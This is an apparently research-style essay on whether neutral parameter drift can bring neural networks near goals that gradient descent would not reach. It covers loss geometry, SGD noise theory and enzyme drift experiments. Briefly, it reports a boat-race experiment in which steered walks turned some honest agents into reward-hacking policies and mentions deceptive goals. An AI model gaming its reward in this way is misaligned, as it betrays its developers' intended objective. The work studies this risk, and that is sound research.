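# Testing Whether Neutral Drift Brings Neural Networks Near Goals That Gradient Descent Cannot Reach

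## The hypothesis and the three claims it contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Many different settings of the weights perform equally well, and a network can keep moving among them long after its performance has stopped improving. According to the neutral drift hypothesis, this aimless movement can bring a network to a setting from which only a small change is needed to produce a new behaviour, including the pursuit of a new goal, even though ordinary training would not have produced that behaviour from the network's earlier setting. If that is right, two networks with the same training score could differ a good deal in how little it takes to turn them into something their developers did not want.

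### Training as movement through a space

Write the parameters of a network as a list, θ. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters: about 16,000 for a toy game-playing agent, 22 million for a modest image classifier. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network at that point does on its training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step a computer works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the point a short way in the opposite direction:

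θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The factor η is the learning rate. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and the error in that estimate changes from step to step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is named for this minibatch noise, which keeps the parameters moving even where the average gradient is zero.

How far the noise can move them depends on the local shape of the loss. Near a minimum, a small displacement δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Training soon reverses any displacement along directions where the loss curves up steeply. The training loss barely changes along the flat directions, where the curvature is close to zero.

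Some flat directions exist for trivial reasons. In a common type of network, you can double the weights into a unit, halve the weights out of it, and compute exactly the same function. More generally, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024) that the map from parameters to models is not one-to-one, so you can always vary the parameters in some directions without changing the model. Flat directions are also plentiful. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) counted a direction as flat if a step of 1% of the weight norm along it left the outputs nearly unchanged. Even their smallest image classifier, on the hardest task, had a large fraction of such directions.

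Neutral drift is movement of the parameters that leaves the training loss unchanged and is not driven by it. The neutral set consists of all parameter settings that can be reached from the current one along a continuous path on which the training loss stays the same, within a stated tolerance.

### Neutral networks in biology

The idea comes from the study of RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of building block that folds into a shape, and far more sequences exist than shapes. In the 1990s, *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (Schuster, Fontana and colleagues) showed by computation that the sequences for a common shape form extensive neutral networks, in which each sequence is one mutation from the next. A population can drift through such a network while its function stays the same, and the set of mutants within its reach changes. *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of the Neutral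 Network of RNA Sequences* (Knezic, Keyhani‐Goldau and Schwalbe, 2022) describes the best-known example, which Schultes and Bartel constructed in 2000. Two ribozymes (RNA molecules that catalyse a chemical reaction) have no apparent structure in common; one joins RNA strands and the other cuts itself. A path of small mutational steps still connects them, through a single sequence that does both jobs weakly. One mutation to that sequence makes the joining activity 90 times higher, and a different single mutation makes the cutting activity 120 times higher.

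How close two such networks are depends on how strictly one defines "the same function". Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, measured both activities in 16,384 related sequences. When a sequence needed full activity to count as part of a network, the networks were about seven mutations apart; when a tenth of that activity was enough, most sequences were one or two mutations from the other network. In their simulations, a period of neutral evolution sped up later adaptation because the population had spread out. Laboratory experiments have tested the same idea on real molecules. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* notes that proteins with nearly identical structures and functions can differ in their capacity to acquire new ones. The idea has also been applied in computing.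 According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Atkinson and colleagues rewrote evolving programs in ways that preserved their behaviour, and these neutral changes altered which regions of program space were accessible.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Carried over to neural networks, the hypothesis bundles three claims:

1. The parameters move materially along flat directions.
2. This movement brings the model nearer to a chosen target behaviour than it would otherwise be.
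3. Gradient descent could not reach that target from the undrifted model.

A model is nearer to a target behaviour the less it has to change, by a stated measure, before it shows that behaviour. The experimenter has to choose the target beforehand. A network could drift a long way through trivial rescalings without getting nearer to any target. It could also drift nearer to a target that gradient descent would have reached anyway. In that case drift is a shortcut, and the more worrying part of the hypothesis fails.

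Of the three claims, movement has the best support. *FlowGenesis* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov that SGD noise causes diffusion-like drift along the minimum-loss region of a two-layer linear network. In larger models, the movement looks more constrained. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compared the movement of one layer of a language model for code with a free random walk. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the layer covered 0.65 of the random-walk distance early in training but only 0.30 late in training, as the region in which the weights wandered tightened. These figures include movement caused by learning, so they do not isolate drift.

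"Materially" needs a definition, and distance in parameter space is a poor one. Huang and colleagues built a procedure that steps along flat directions, uses a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs, and recomputes the flat directions as it goes. They applied it to an image classifier and steered it towards unfamiliar internal representations. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, but the representations ended up less similar to the original's than those of any separately trained model in the comparison. Much of that change was due to the steering. But Huang and colleagues also took random, undirected steps along flat directions in small recurrent networks trained on a memory task. The original networks stored eight memory states as eight fixed points of their internal activity. After an undirected walk, the fixed points were gone and the activity kept moving within eight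 separate regions, while the outputs still solved the task. So random movement at nearly constant loss can change how a network works, at least when a repair step preserves its function.

There is much less evidence for nearness, and biology provides less of it than one might expect. Schuster and Fontana describe "shape space covering", meaning that all typical RNA shapes occur in a small neighbourhood of any random sequence. A population is therefore fairly close to any typical shape without drift, and needs drift only to come within a mutation or so of it. In the simulations of *The Ascent of the Abundant*, populations moved readily from one abundant shape to another but often failed to evolve rare ones. A test in neural networks could likewise go wrong if its target is so common that every model is near it, or so rare that drift makes no difference.

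One suggestive correlation comes from *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), which found that neural networks whose internal representations drifted more were also better at learning new tasks. But the experimenters varied the drift with a penalty that tied the network to its old representation, which can hinder learning directly. The networks were also learning new tasks throughout, so the drift was not neutral.

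Nobody appears to have tested the three claims together. Two searches of arXiv and one of the web and discussion forums, in autumn 2026, found no experiment that lets a network drift at constant training loss and then compares how close it and an undrifted copy are to a fixed target. The closest is another experiment by Huang and colleagues, on a toy boat race. An agent moves around a small square track and earns a proxy reward each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. It can cheat by stepping on and off a single tile, which earns the reward without progress round the track. The experimenters trained ten agents on true progress, and all learned to circle the track. They then moved each agent along directions that preserved its proxy reward, steering towards actions as different as possible from its original ones. Three of the ten ended up cheating.

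This shows that a cheating policy can lie close to an honest one, connected by a path along which the proxy reward stays nearly constant. It does not show that drift would find the path, because the experimenters steered every step towards different behaviour. The walks were also not neutral with respect to true progress, the original training objective, which fell to zero in the three cheating policies while the proxy reward held steady.

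### Why "unreachable" needs three qualifiers

The boat race also shows that a behaviour can be called unreachable only relative to a training objective. The ten agents trained on true progress did not learn the exploit, but Huang and colleagues report that an agent trained on the proxy reward alone discovers it by itself. The two cases use the same network and differ only in the objective.

Whether gradient descent can reach a target also depends on the starting point. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) trained a small network on a succession of random labelling tasks, and after 50 of them its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. Almost every target is out of reach from such a starting point, for reasons unrelated to the target. The third qualifier is the budget. A count of training steps alone is not enough, since a larger learning rate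 moves the weights further per step. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps and calls the product reach. A budget could be defined the same way.

Let R(θ, J, B) be the set of models that gradient descent finds from starting point θ, on objective J, within budget B. The third claim is that no model in R(θ_undrifted, J, B) shows the target behaviour. Since training is partly random, "no model" has to mean a success rate below some stated level over many runs. The claim is only interesting if R(θ_drifted, J, B) contains a model that shows the behaviour.

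The claims about nearness and unreachability concern a single scale if the experimenter measures nearness by the amount of fine-tuning, in steps, examples or parameter change, that a model needs to reach a set level of the target behaviour, and fine-tunes with the same objective J. The nearness claim is then that drift reduced this amount, and the unreachability claim is that the undrifted model needed more than the budget allowed. A generous budget can make the unreachability claim false without any change in the networks.

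### The contrast to estimate

The quantity of interest is causal: how much nearer the model is because it drifted. Let N(θ) be nearness to the target, scored so that a higher value means less change needed. The contrast is then

Δ = E[N(θ_drifted)] − E[N(θ_undrifted)], with |L(θ_drifted) − L(θ_undrifted)| ≤ τ

where E is the average over repeated runs and τ is the tolerance on training loss. The runs in which the parameters drift form the drift arm, and the matched runs in which the experimenter prevents or reduces drift form the control arm. A network is a convenient subject for this, because one can copy it exactly and send the copies down different paths.

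The two models are compared at equal training loss so that one doesn't do better simply because it is better trained. They can still behave differently outside the training conditions, and the hypothesis depends on this. Huang and colleagues give a clear example with simulated flies that track an odour to its source. The original agent failed every episode with a sparse odour plume or noisy wind. A steered walk along flat directions produced an agent with a comparable training return that succeeded in some of those episodes.

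The experimenter should choose the tolerance τ carefully, because a loose τ could let the drift arm get nearer to the goal by giving up performance. With the ribozymes, lowering the bar for activity reduced the distance between the two networks from seven mutations to one or two. The experimenter should also hold the loss steady during the drift. Selecting runs with matching loss afterwards would also select for whatever else those runs had in common.

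### Rival explanations

A positive Δ alone is not evidence for drift, because the drifted model may have kept learning, and learning brings models nearer to many things. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola found that task-specialised parameter settings are a negligible share of those surrounding small or undertrained models, but a substantial share of those surrounding large, well-pretrained ones. A level loss curve does not rule out continued learning. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* describes channels along which the loss falls very slowly while two neurons gradually merge into a different kind of unit. Without careful inspection, such a channel looks like a flat minimum, and common training methods reach these channels with high probability in a range of regression problems.

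Movement at nearly constant loss can also have a direction. Training tends to favour flatter regions. University of Oxford's *new study explains why neural networks prefer flatter solutions* describes work by Wang and Roberts (2026) on a mechanism that operates during training instabilities and helps explain this preference. If the target lies on the flatter side, every drifted model will end up nearer to it. Because a systematic pull would have caused this, we could learn little from the result about a target that lies elsewhere.

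General fragility is another possible explanation. A damaged model needs little change to show the target behaviour, but it also needs little change to show almost any other behaviour. To address a similar concern about their image classifier, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the original weights until accuracy fell as much as it had on the walk. The noisy network's representations stayed above 0.98 in similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so damage could not explain the change seen on the walk. A drift experiment needs a similar control, such as measuring nearness to several behaviours that nobody expected drift to favour. Damage can also hide a real effect, because a network that has lost its plasticity, or ability to learn, will seem far from every target. The distance the weights have moved does not settle whether a network has lost this ability.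 In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), which trained networks by evolutionary methods, weight drift did not correlate with loss of plasticity.

The remaining explanation is chance, which enters through the seed, the random number that sets a run's initial weights and data order. Suppose an experiment has ten runs in each arm, and three drifted models reach the target while no control does. If drift made no difference and three of the twenty runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would be in the drift arm about one time in ten.

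### Whether gradient descent needs drift at all

Some sceptics reject the basic analogy with evolution. In the simplest picture of evolution, a mutation changes one thing and has to survive selection before the next one arrives, so a function that requires several changes, none of them useful alone, depends on neutral steps. *On the Accessibility of Adaptive Phenotypes of a Bacterial Metabolic Network* gives a similar reason why neutral networks matter, which is that they let the search continue by drift even where the map from genotype to phenotype is rugged. Gradient descent changes all the weights at every step and can strengthen all the parts of a mechanism together, so it should have less need for neutral drift. A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, goes further and suggests that gradient descent may build two algorithms at once, one that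 currently dominates the output and a better one that the network does not yet rely on much.

Skriloff's results give the sceptics some support. He took a model of evolution in alternating environments and replaced the organisms with small networks that learn two sets of labels in turn. In the biological version, the size of the neutral set helps control how well a genotype copes with both environments. Across 9,720 training runs, neutral-set size explained at most 0.03% of the variance in the networks' results, while the share of labels on which the two tasks disagreed explained between 50% and 94%. Skriloff suggests that this is because an evolving population samples many points of its neutral set, while a single training run occupies only one. He predicts that neutral-set size would matter more in ensembles of networks or under strong added noise, but did not test this. The experiment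 used tiny Boolean tasks and measured the effect of a neutral set's size, which is different from movement through the set, so the result counts against the analogy with evolution more than against drift itself.

The sceptics' argument also has a gap, because gradient descent follows the local slope of the training loss however many weights it changes at once. This helps build a mechanism whose half-formed parts already lower the loss a little, but it gives no guidance towards behaviour that doesn't affect the loss. A goal that changes behaviour only outside training could be of that kind, though researchers dispute whether gradient descent can reach deceptive goals by other routes. Drift is one of the few remaining ways to get closer to such a goal, but drift is also unguided, and in a space of millions of dimensions most random movement may lead nowhere near it.

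## What theory predicts about drift and distance

How poor the odds of unguided movement are depends mostly on geometry, and one can work out much of the answer on paper. The noise in ordinary training complicates this, because it tends to be weakest along the flat directions, which are the ones a network would have to drift along.

### A random walk on level ground

Suppose the loss is perfectly level, so that nothing pushes the parameters back after they move. At each step, every parameter changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance q, independently of the other parameters and of all earlier steps. After T steps, the displacement of a single parameter is the sum of T such amounts, and its variance is Tq. The squared length of the whole displacement Δθ is the sum of the squared displacements of all d parameters, so on average

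E‖Δθ‖² = Tqd

The expected squared distance grows in proportion to both the number of steps, T, and the number of dimensions, d. It equals ds², where s = √(Tq) is the standard deviation of the displacement in one coordinate.

Evolution strategies, a way of training without gradients, come close to this idealisation. At each step the computer makes N copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the noise vectors that scored well. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, work out what happens where the score does not depend on the weights at all. The update is (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ. Here α is the step size, εᵢ is the noise vector for copy i, with independent standard normal entries, and Zᵢ is that copy's score after standardising (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation).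 On level ground the scores differ only by luck, so Zᵢ is independent of εᵢ. The squares of the N standardised scores add up to N, which gives each parameter's update a variance of (α²/N²) × N = α²/N. Substituting this for q gives

E‖Δθ‖² = α²Td/N

where Δθ is the difference between the final and initial weights, T is the number of steps, d is the number of parameters and N is the number of noisy copies per step (not the nearness score N(θ)).

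According to the formula, a model can move far without any single weight changing much. With the settings Hoy and colleagues used on a language model of about 4 billion parameters (α = 0.00075 and N = 30), 100 steps change a typical weight by only 0.0014 but move the whole model a distance of about 87. The drift they measured in two language models was within 4% of the prediction, although both models were learning a task at the time.

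Gradient descent without noise does not drift along flat directions, where the gradient is zero. Any drift in ordinary training has to come from minibatch noise, which differs in several ways from the noise in evolution strategies.

### Minibatch noise is weakest where drift needs it

Minibatch noise exists because different training examples have different gradients. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on example i is (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)∇fᵢ(θ), where fᵢ(θ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the correct answer. Once the network fits every example exactly, fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ is zero for all of them, so every minibatch gradient is zero and the parameters stop moving.

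In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) started networks at parameter settings with 100% training accuracy but poor accuracy on new data. They explain that plain SGD would have stayed there because both the gradient and its noise vanish at any global minimum of the training loss. When they randomly flipped labels with probability 0.2 during training, the networks moved to flatter settings that did much better on new data.

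An absorbing state is a configuration that a random process can enter but not leave. Zhang and Martiniani (2024), in *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, studied a model in which SGD separates overlapping spheres by picking overlapping pairs at random and pushing them apart. When the spheres fill less than about 64% of the space, they eventually reach an arrangement without overlaps and stop moving. Above that density, some overlaps always remain, so the spheres keep moving. The model is only an analogy for a trained network, with spheres standing in for the categories that a classifier must keep apart. By this analogy, SGD should stop moving the weights of a network large enough to fit its whole training set, but should keep moving those of a language model that cannot predict every next word.

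A network that keeps moving may still get little noise along its flat directions. If moving along a direction u changes none of the network's outputs on the training data, then ∇fᵢ·u = 0 for every example. No example's loss gradient then has a component along u, so the noise has none either, however large the errors are. Noise remains along flat directions where the loss rises on some examples and falls equally on others, because the individual gradients there are not zero.

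A forum post, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, shows what this does in landscapes with one or two parameters. In one of them, a line of minima leads to an even flatter point. If the loss curves up on either side of the line, noise pushes the parameters off it, the gradient there has a component along the line, and the runs zigzag to the flattest point. If the loss is also very flat on either side, the runs get stuck near the line, and their distance to the flattest point stays constant even though no barrier blocks them. According to the post, such landscapes are very different from those of real networks, and large language models are not usually trained to convergence.

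Noise can also reach the flat directions indirectly. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, analysed small linear networks that learn to ignore part of their input. In one of them, an input that mixes relevant and irrelevant parts still pushes the weights slightly off the set of solutions, even after learning has finished. Off the set, the noise has a component parallel to it, so the weights slowly drift. The drift rate is proportional to η³, where η is the learning rate, so halving η slows the drift by a factor of eight. If the noise along the solution set did not vanish on the set itself, the rate would be proportional to η², and halving η would slow the drift by a factor of four. The drift is also faster when the irrelevant part of the data has more dimensions or more variance. Adding equal Gaussian noise to every weight produces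 drift with a different geometry, so an experimenter cannot assume that such noise is a fair substitute for the noise that arises in training.

Real networks keep moving, though not as a simple random walk. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five standard image classifiers after their performance had converged. The squared displacement grew as Tᶜ, where T is the number of steps. A random walk has c = 1, and any other exponent means that movements at different times are correlated. According to their theory, the parameters oscillate across the valleys of the loss, and the exponent falls when later movements partly cancel earlier ones. A larger learning rate lengthens each step but also strengthens this cancellation, so the network can travel more slowly overall. Raising the learning rate therefore does not reliably increase drift.

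### Pulls along the valley floor

Theory also predicts that noise moves networks in particular directions along the set of minima. The simplest example is a valley with two parameters,

L(x, y) = ½h(x)y²

where h(x) is the curvature across the valley at position x. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, y = 0, so one might expect x to wander freely. But noise keeps y away from zero, and then the downhill force has a component along the valley, −½h′(x)y², which pushes x towards places where the valley is wider. Because y is squared, it makes no difference on which side of the floor the parameters are. The small pushes add up instead of cancelling.

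Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, calculated where such a system ends up if the noise across the valley has κ times the variance of the noise along it. Their solution implies that the time a run spends at a position is proportional to F raised to the power κ, where F = 1/√h measures flatness. A run therefore spends twice as long in a place that is twice as flat if the two kinds of noise are equal, and about a thousand times as long if κ is 10.

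Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general result of this kind for small learning rates. The pull along the set of minima moves the parameters by an amount of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate. Noticeable movement therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or roughly ten thousand at a learning rate of 0.01. An earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues (2020) covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for noticeable movement when η is very small.

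In the analysis by Li and colleagues, the kind of noise determines whether the parameters drift randomly along the set of minima. Equal noise in all directions produces a random walk along the set but also a pull towards flatter points, so it is not exactly neutral. Label noise produces no random walk, because its covariance is proportional to the Hessian, which is zero along the set. As the learning rate goes to zero, the parameters follow a fixed path that lowers the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures in all directions), and two runs from the same start end in the same place. An experiment that used label noise to make a network drift would therefore mainly test whether flatter models are nearer to the target.

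Noise can also pull a network towards simpler structures. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero for most common activation functions, so the neuron stays switched off. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they get identical updates and remain identical.

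Near such a set, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, and noise of this kind pulls the parameters toward the set. For example, if each update multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave the weight at 0.75 of its original size. After many updates it is almost certainly close to zero. In Chen and colleagues' continuous version, the gradient makes the weight grow at a rate μ, the noise has relative strength ζ, and the weight collapses to zero whenever μ < ζ²/2. Strong noise can therefore collapse a weight even when the gradient pushes it away from zero. Such a collapse can raise the training loss and is not neutral. When μ is zero, the collapse does not raise the loss, but it still removes directions in which the network could later have drifted.

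Even rescalings that leave a network's function unchanged are not neutral under SGD. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that at a finite learning rate η, SGD behaves as though it were minimising the loss plus a term proportional to η times the mean squared size of the minibatch gradient. Rescaling doesn't change the loss, but it changes the gradients and therefore the extra term. Without weight decay, a network with ReLU units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs) settles where the gradients of its layers have equal mean squared size. The only continuous symmetries that can survive are those that preserve the overall size of the weights, such as rotations of the hidden layer in a linear network. This fits the results of Pashakhanloo, whose linear networks drift by rotating their internal representations. Ziyin and colleagues expect that even rotations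 would not be neutral under an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

The pull can be towards flat or sharp minima, depending on the training method. In Zhang and Martiniani's sphere model, SGD with small batches favours flat minima when the spheres are too crowded to separate, while a related method that updates randomly chosen coordinates favours sharp ones.

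### Random movement and the distance to a target

The hypothesis in its pure form does not rely on any of these pulls, so consider a displacement δ that is purely random. Let the target be a single point p at distance r from the starting point θ. After the displacement, the squared distance is

‖θ + δ − p‖² = r² + 2δ·(θ − p) + ‖δ‖²

The middle term is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero. The last term averages ds². The expected squared distance therefore rises from r² to r² + ds², wherever the target is. With a million parameters, r = 1 and s = 0.01, the model's distance from the target grows from 1 to about 10. Only movement along the line to the target can bring the model nearer, and it is as likely to point away from the target as towards it. Movement at right angles to the line, in the other d − 1 dimensions, always adds to the distance.

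This is too pessimistic, because many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. A better model of a target is a flat set of codimension k, meaning that the parameters must meet k independent conditions and are otherwise free. In three-dimensional space, a plane has codimension 1, a line 2 and a point 3. Only drift in the k directions perpendicular to the target set changes the distance to it, so the expected squared distance rises by ks² instead of ds².

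A model can still get nearer by luck. Let δ₁ be the displacement straight towards the target set. It lowers the squared distance by 2rδ₁, while the drift in all k perpendicular directions adds about ks². The model therefore ends up nearer if δ₁ is greater than ks²/2r. Since δ₁ has a standard deviation of s, the probability for a small drift is about

P(nearer) ≈ Φ(−ks/2r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

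Getting much nearer is another matter. Suppose a random walk could go on for ever, and count the target as reached once the walk is within a distance ε of it. In one or two perpendicular dimensions the walk is certain to succeed eventually. In three or more it may wander off and never return. Write ρ for the current distance to the target. The average value of ρ^(2−k) stays constant as the walk proceeds, until it stops. At the start the value is r^(2−k). By the end, the walk has either come within ε, where the value is ε^(2−k), or wandered away for good, where it falls to zero. If p is the probability of success, then p × ε^(2−k) = r^(2−k), which gives

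p = (ε/r)^(k−2)

| Codimension k | Chance of ending nearer after a small drift (r = 1, s = 0.01) | Chance of ever halving the distance (ε = r/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | certain |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 400 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |

At codimension 10, almost half of all small drifts bring the model slightly nearer to the goal, but only one in 256 walks of unlimited length ever halves the distance. At codimension 100, the best of a thousand small drifts would typically end less than 3% closer. Drifting for longer lets the lucky runs get closer but makes them rarer. Taking sixteen times as many steps quadruples s, which at codimension 100 lowers the chance of ending nearer from 0.31 to 0.02.

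Even a low codimension does not help if reaching the target requires moving in a direction that changes the loss. Suppose the neutral set is the line y = 0 and the target is the line y = 1. A model can drift along the first line indefinitely and remain at a distance of 1 from the second. More generally, drift can only reduce the part of the distance that lies along flat directions. If that part is 0.6 and the part along curved directions is 0.8, the total distance is 1, and neutral drift cannot reduce it below 0.8. A goal could be out of reach in this way if it requires changes to circuits that the training loss depends on.

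The one sort of target that random drift approaches on average is one that surrounds the model. Suppose a model works properly inside a ball of radius R and fails in some way everywhere outside it. If the model starts at the centre, its distance to failure starts at R and shrinks by roughly s√d as it drifts. This is the fragility problem in geometric form. If the experimenter defines the target so loosely that most kinds of damage count, drift will seem to bring models nearer to it.

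It is not known how many conditions a realistic target imposes. Some behaviours may impose almost none. Large pretrained models, for instance, need no drift to be near the task-specialised settings that Gan and Isola found around them. For other behaviours, singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies flat regions, offers one way to estimate the number. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* explains that the theory's learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of parameters around a minimum shrinks as the permitted loss is lowered. With k ordinary conditions and a loss that rises quadratically as the parameters violate them, the volume shrinks as the permitted loss to the power k/2. Twice the learning coefficient of a loss that measures the target behaviour would therefore be an effective codimension, which would at least let an experimenter rank candidate targets before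 drifting towards any of them.

The geometry supports only a narrower version of the hypothesis. Neutral drift can bring a few runs close to targets of low codimension that lie partly along flat directions, but it should not bring models nearer to a specific target on average. An experiment should therefore measure the share of runs that get close as well as the mean distance, and it will need many runs to estimate that share. If the mean distance falls, a steady pull toward the target is a likelier explanation than neutral drift. Displacement from a steady pull grows in proportion to T, while random displacement grows only as √T, so even a weak pull can outweigh the noise over a long run. This argument applies strictly to distance in parameter space. The amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the target need not follow that distance, and its average could fall even if the average distance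 rises.

Rare successes matter more in biology because many members of a population drift at once. If each member had an independent 1 in 256 chance of success, a population of a thousand would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Members of real populations share ancestors, so their chances are not independent, but a population is still much more likely to produce a success than a single training run. This supports Skriloff's suggestion that neutral sets matter more to populations than to individual networks.

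### Where curvature and weight decay break these calculations

Few directions in a real network are perfectly flat. Along a direction with curvature h, each update multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh before adding new noise of variance q, so the variance of the displacement levels off at about q/(2ηh). Hoy and colleagues derive the equivalent limit for evolution strategies. The variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps only along directions with no curvature.

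Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes even that exception. If its strength is γ, the limit becomes q/(2η(h + γ)), which is finite when h is zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a perfectly flat direction stops behaving like a free random walk after about 10,000 steps.

Confinement can either help or hinder a walk in reaching a target. A confined walk cannot drift away forever, so given unlimited time it will come close to any point in the directions in which it moves, whatever the codimension. But this may take extremely long. If the target is a plane five standard deviations from the centre of the walk, the chance that the model is beyond it at a given moment is about 3 in 10 million.

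Weight decay has a more severe effect under minibatch noise. In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature h, so with weight decay γ the spread of the parameters along a direction is proportional to h/(h + γ). Without weight decay, the parameters spread equally in all curved directions, because steeper directions have both more noise and a stronger restoring force. With weight decay, a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of γ gets only about 1% of the full spread. On this account, training with weight decay explores the flattest directions least, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires.

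The evidence for this part of the theory is thin. Kunin and colleagues call their simplifying assumptions strong, and they tested the prediction of equal spread on an image classifier by comparing the direction of greatest curvature with the one ranked thirtieth. The curvatures differed by a factor of about six, and the training path spread about equally along both directions. But in a network with millions of parameters, both directions are among the steepest, so the test doesn't show what happens in the flat ones.

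Weight decay also gives the movement a direction. Any weight that is not needed to keep the training loss low shrinks towards zero, at a rate that depends on γ and the learning rate. This counts as neutral drift only if the training loss is defined to exclude the weight penalty. Under either definition, the movement is predictable and will bring the model nearer to some targets and further from others. A control arm with a different weight decay would therefore differ from the drift arm in more than the amount of drift.

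Finally, real neutral sets and the sets of parameters that produce a given behaviour both bend, so the calculations for flat sets hold only over distances short enough that the bending is negligible. A target that runs parallel to the neutral set near the starting point may be much closer to it farther along. This may have happened on the steered walks in the boat race, but an undirected walk benefits only if it reaches the region where the two are closer.

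## Evolution experiments that let a system drift and then test it

Biologists have run laboratory versions of the experiment the hypothesis calls for. They hold one function of an enzyme steady, let the rest of the molecule drift, and then measure how well the enzyme performs a function they didn't select for. If the geometry of random movement applies here, drift should spread these measurements out without improving their average.

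### Enzymes that drift under a fixed threshold

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the molecule it acts on is its substrate. Most enzymes also act weakly on other substrates. Biologists call these side activities promiscuous, and many think new enzymes evolve when selection starts to favour an activity that used to be incidental.

In *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*, Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007) studied how much an enzyme's side activities change while it keeps doing its main job. They used variants of a bacterial enzyme, cytochrome P450 BM3, from a companion experiment described in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. In each generation, the experimenters copied the gene with a method that introduces about 1.4 mutations per copy, then put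 the copies into bacteria. A mutant passed if it converted at least 75% as much of one chosen substrate as the parent did. Every mutant that passed had the same chance of contributing to the next generation, so no mutation could spread by making the enzyme better.

The companion experiment compared three ways of drifting. In 22 single lineages, the experimenters tested one mutant per generation for 25 generations and kept the previous sequence whenever the mutant failed. In one large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations and pooled all those that passed. In four more lineages, they kept every mutant, working or not, for 12 generations. By generation 12, these unselected lineages had gathered about 17 mutations per gene and the 22 single lineages only about 5, so the threshold kept most mutations from accumulating.

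Staying put after a failure keeps the drift neutral. When mutations arrive one at a time, the lineage spends equal time, in the long run, at every sequence in its neutral network. If the experimenters had instead drawn new mutants until one passed, the lineage would have spent more time at sequences with many working neighbours. The large population did gather at such sequences, because they leave more surviving offspring. By the end, 50% of random mutants of its enzymes still worked, compared with 39% for the single lineages and 48% for the original parent. An experimenter who makes a neural network drift by proposing random steps and rejecting those that raise the loss must also choose whether to stay put or redraw after a rejection. Redrawing until a step succeeds would pull the network towards flatter regions.

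The starting point matters too. The experimenters began with an enzyme engineered for maximum activity and drifted it for 16 generations before the real experiment. Far more sequences encode a poor enzyme than a good one, so a finely tuned enzyme drifts towards the lowest activity that the threshold allows. A trained network should do the same. In a space of many dimensions, most settings within the tolerance τ have a loss close to the limit, so a network that drifts freely will end up with a loss almost τ higher than it began with. A control arm that stays at the baseline would then differ from the drift arm in loss as well as in position.

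Bloom and colleagues measured the activity of 34 of the drifted enzymes on five substrates that had played no part in the selection. They dropped ten others because the bacteria produced too little of them for an accurate measurement. The 34 had an average of four amino-acid changes each. Several had become nearly four times as active on at least one of the five substrates, and others had become less active by a similar factor. Earlier experiments that selected the same enzyme directly for a new activity raised that activity more than this, by 10 to 40 times.

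On three of the substrates, some drifted enzymes were more active than the parent and others were less active, as the geometry predicts. On a fourth, 2-phenoxyethanol, most were more active. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the parent being worse at the reaction than a typical enzyme that meets the threshold, so that most neutral mutations improved it. The same could happen in a network experiment. If the baseline checkpoint is unusually far from the target, drift will bring it nearer on average just by making it more typical, and the effect will disappear with a different baseline.

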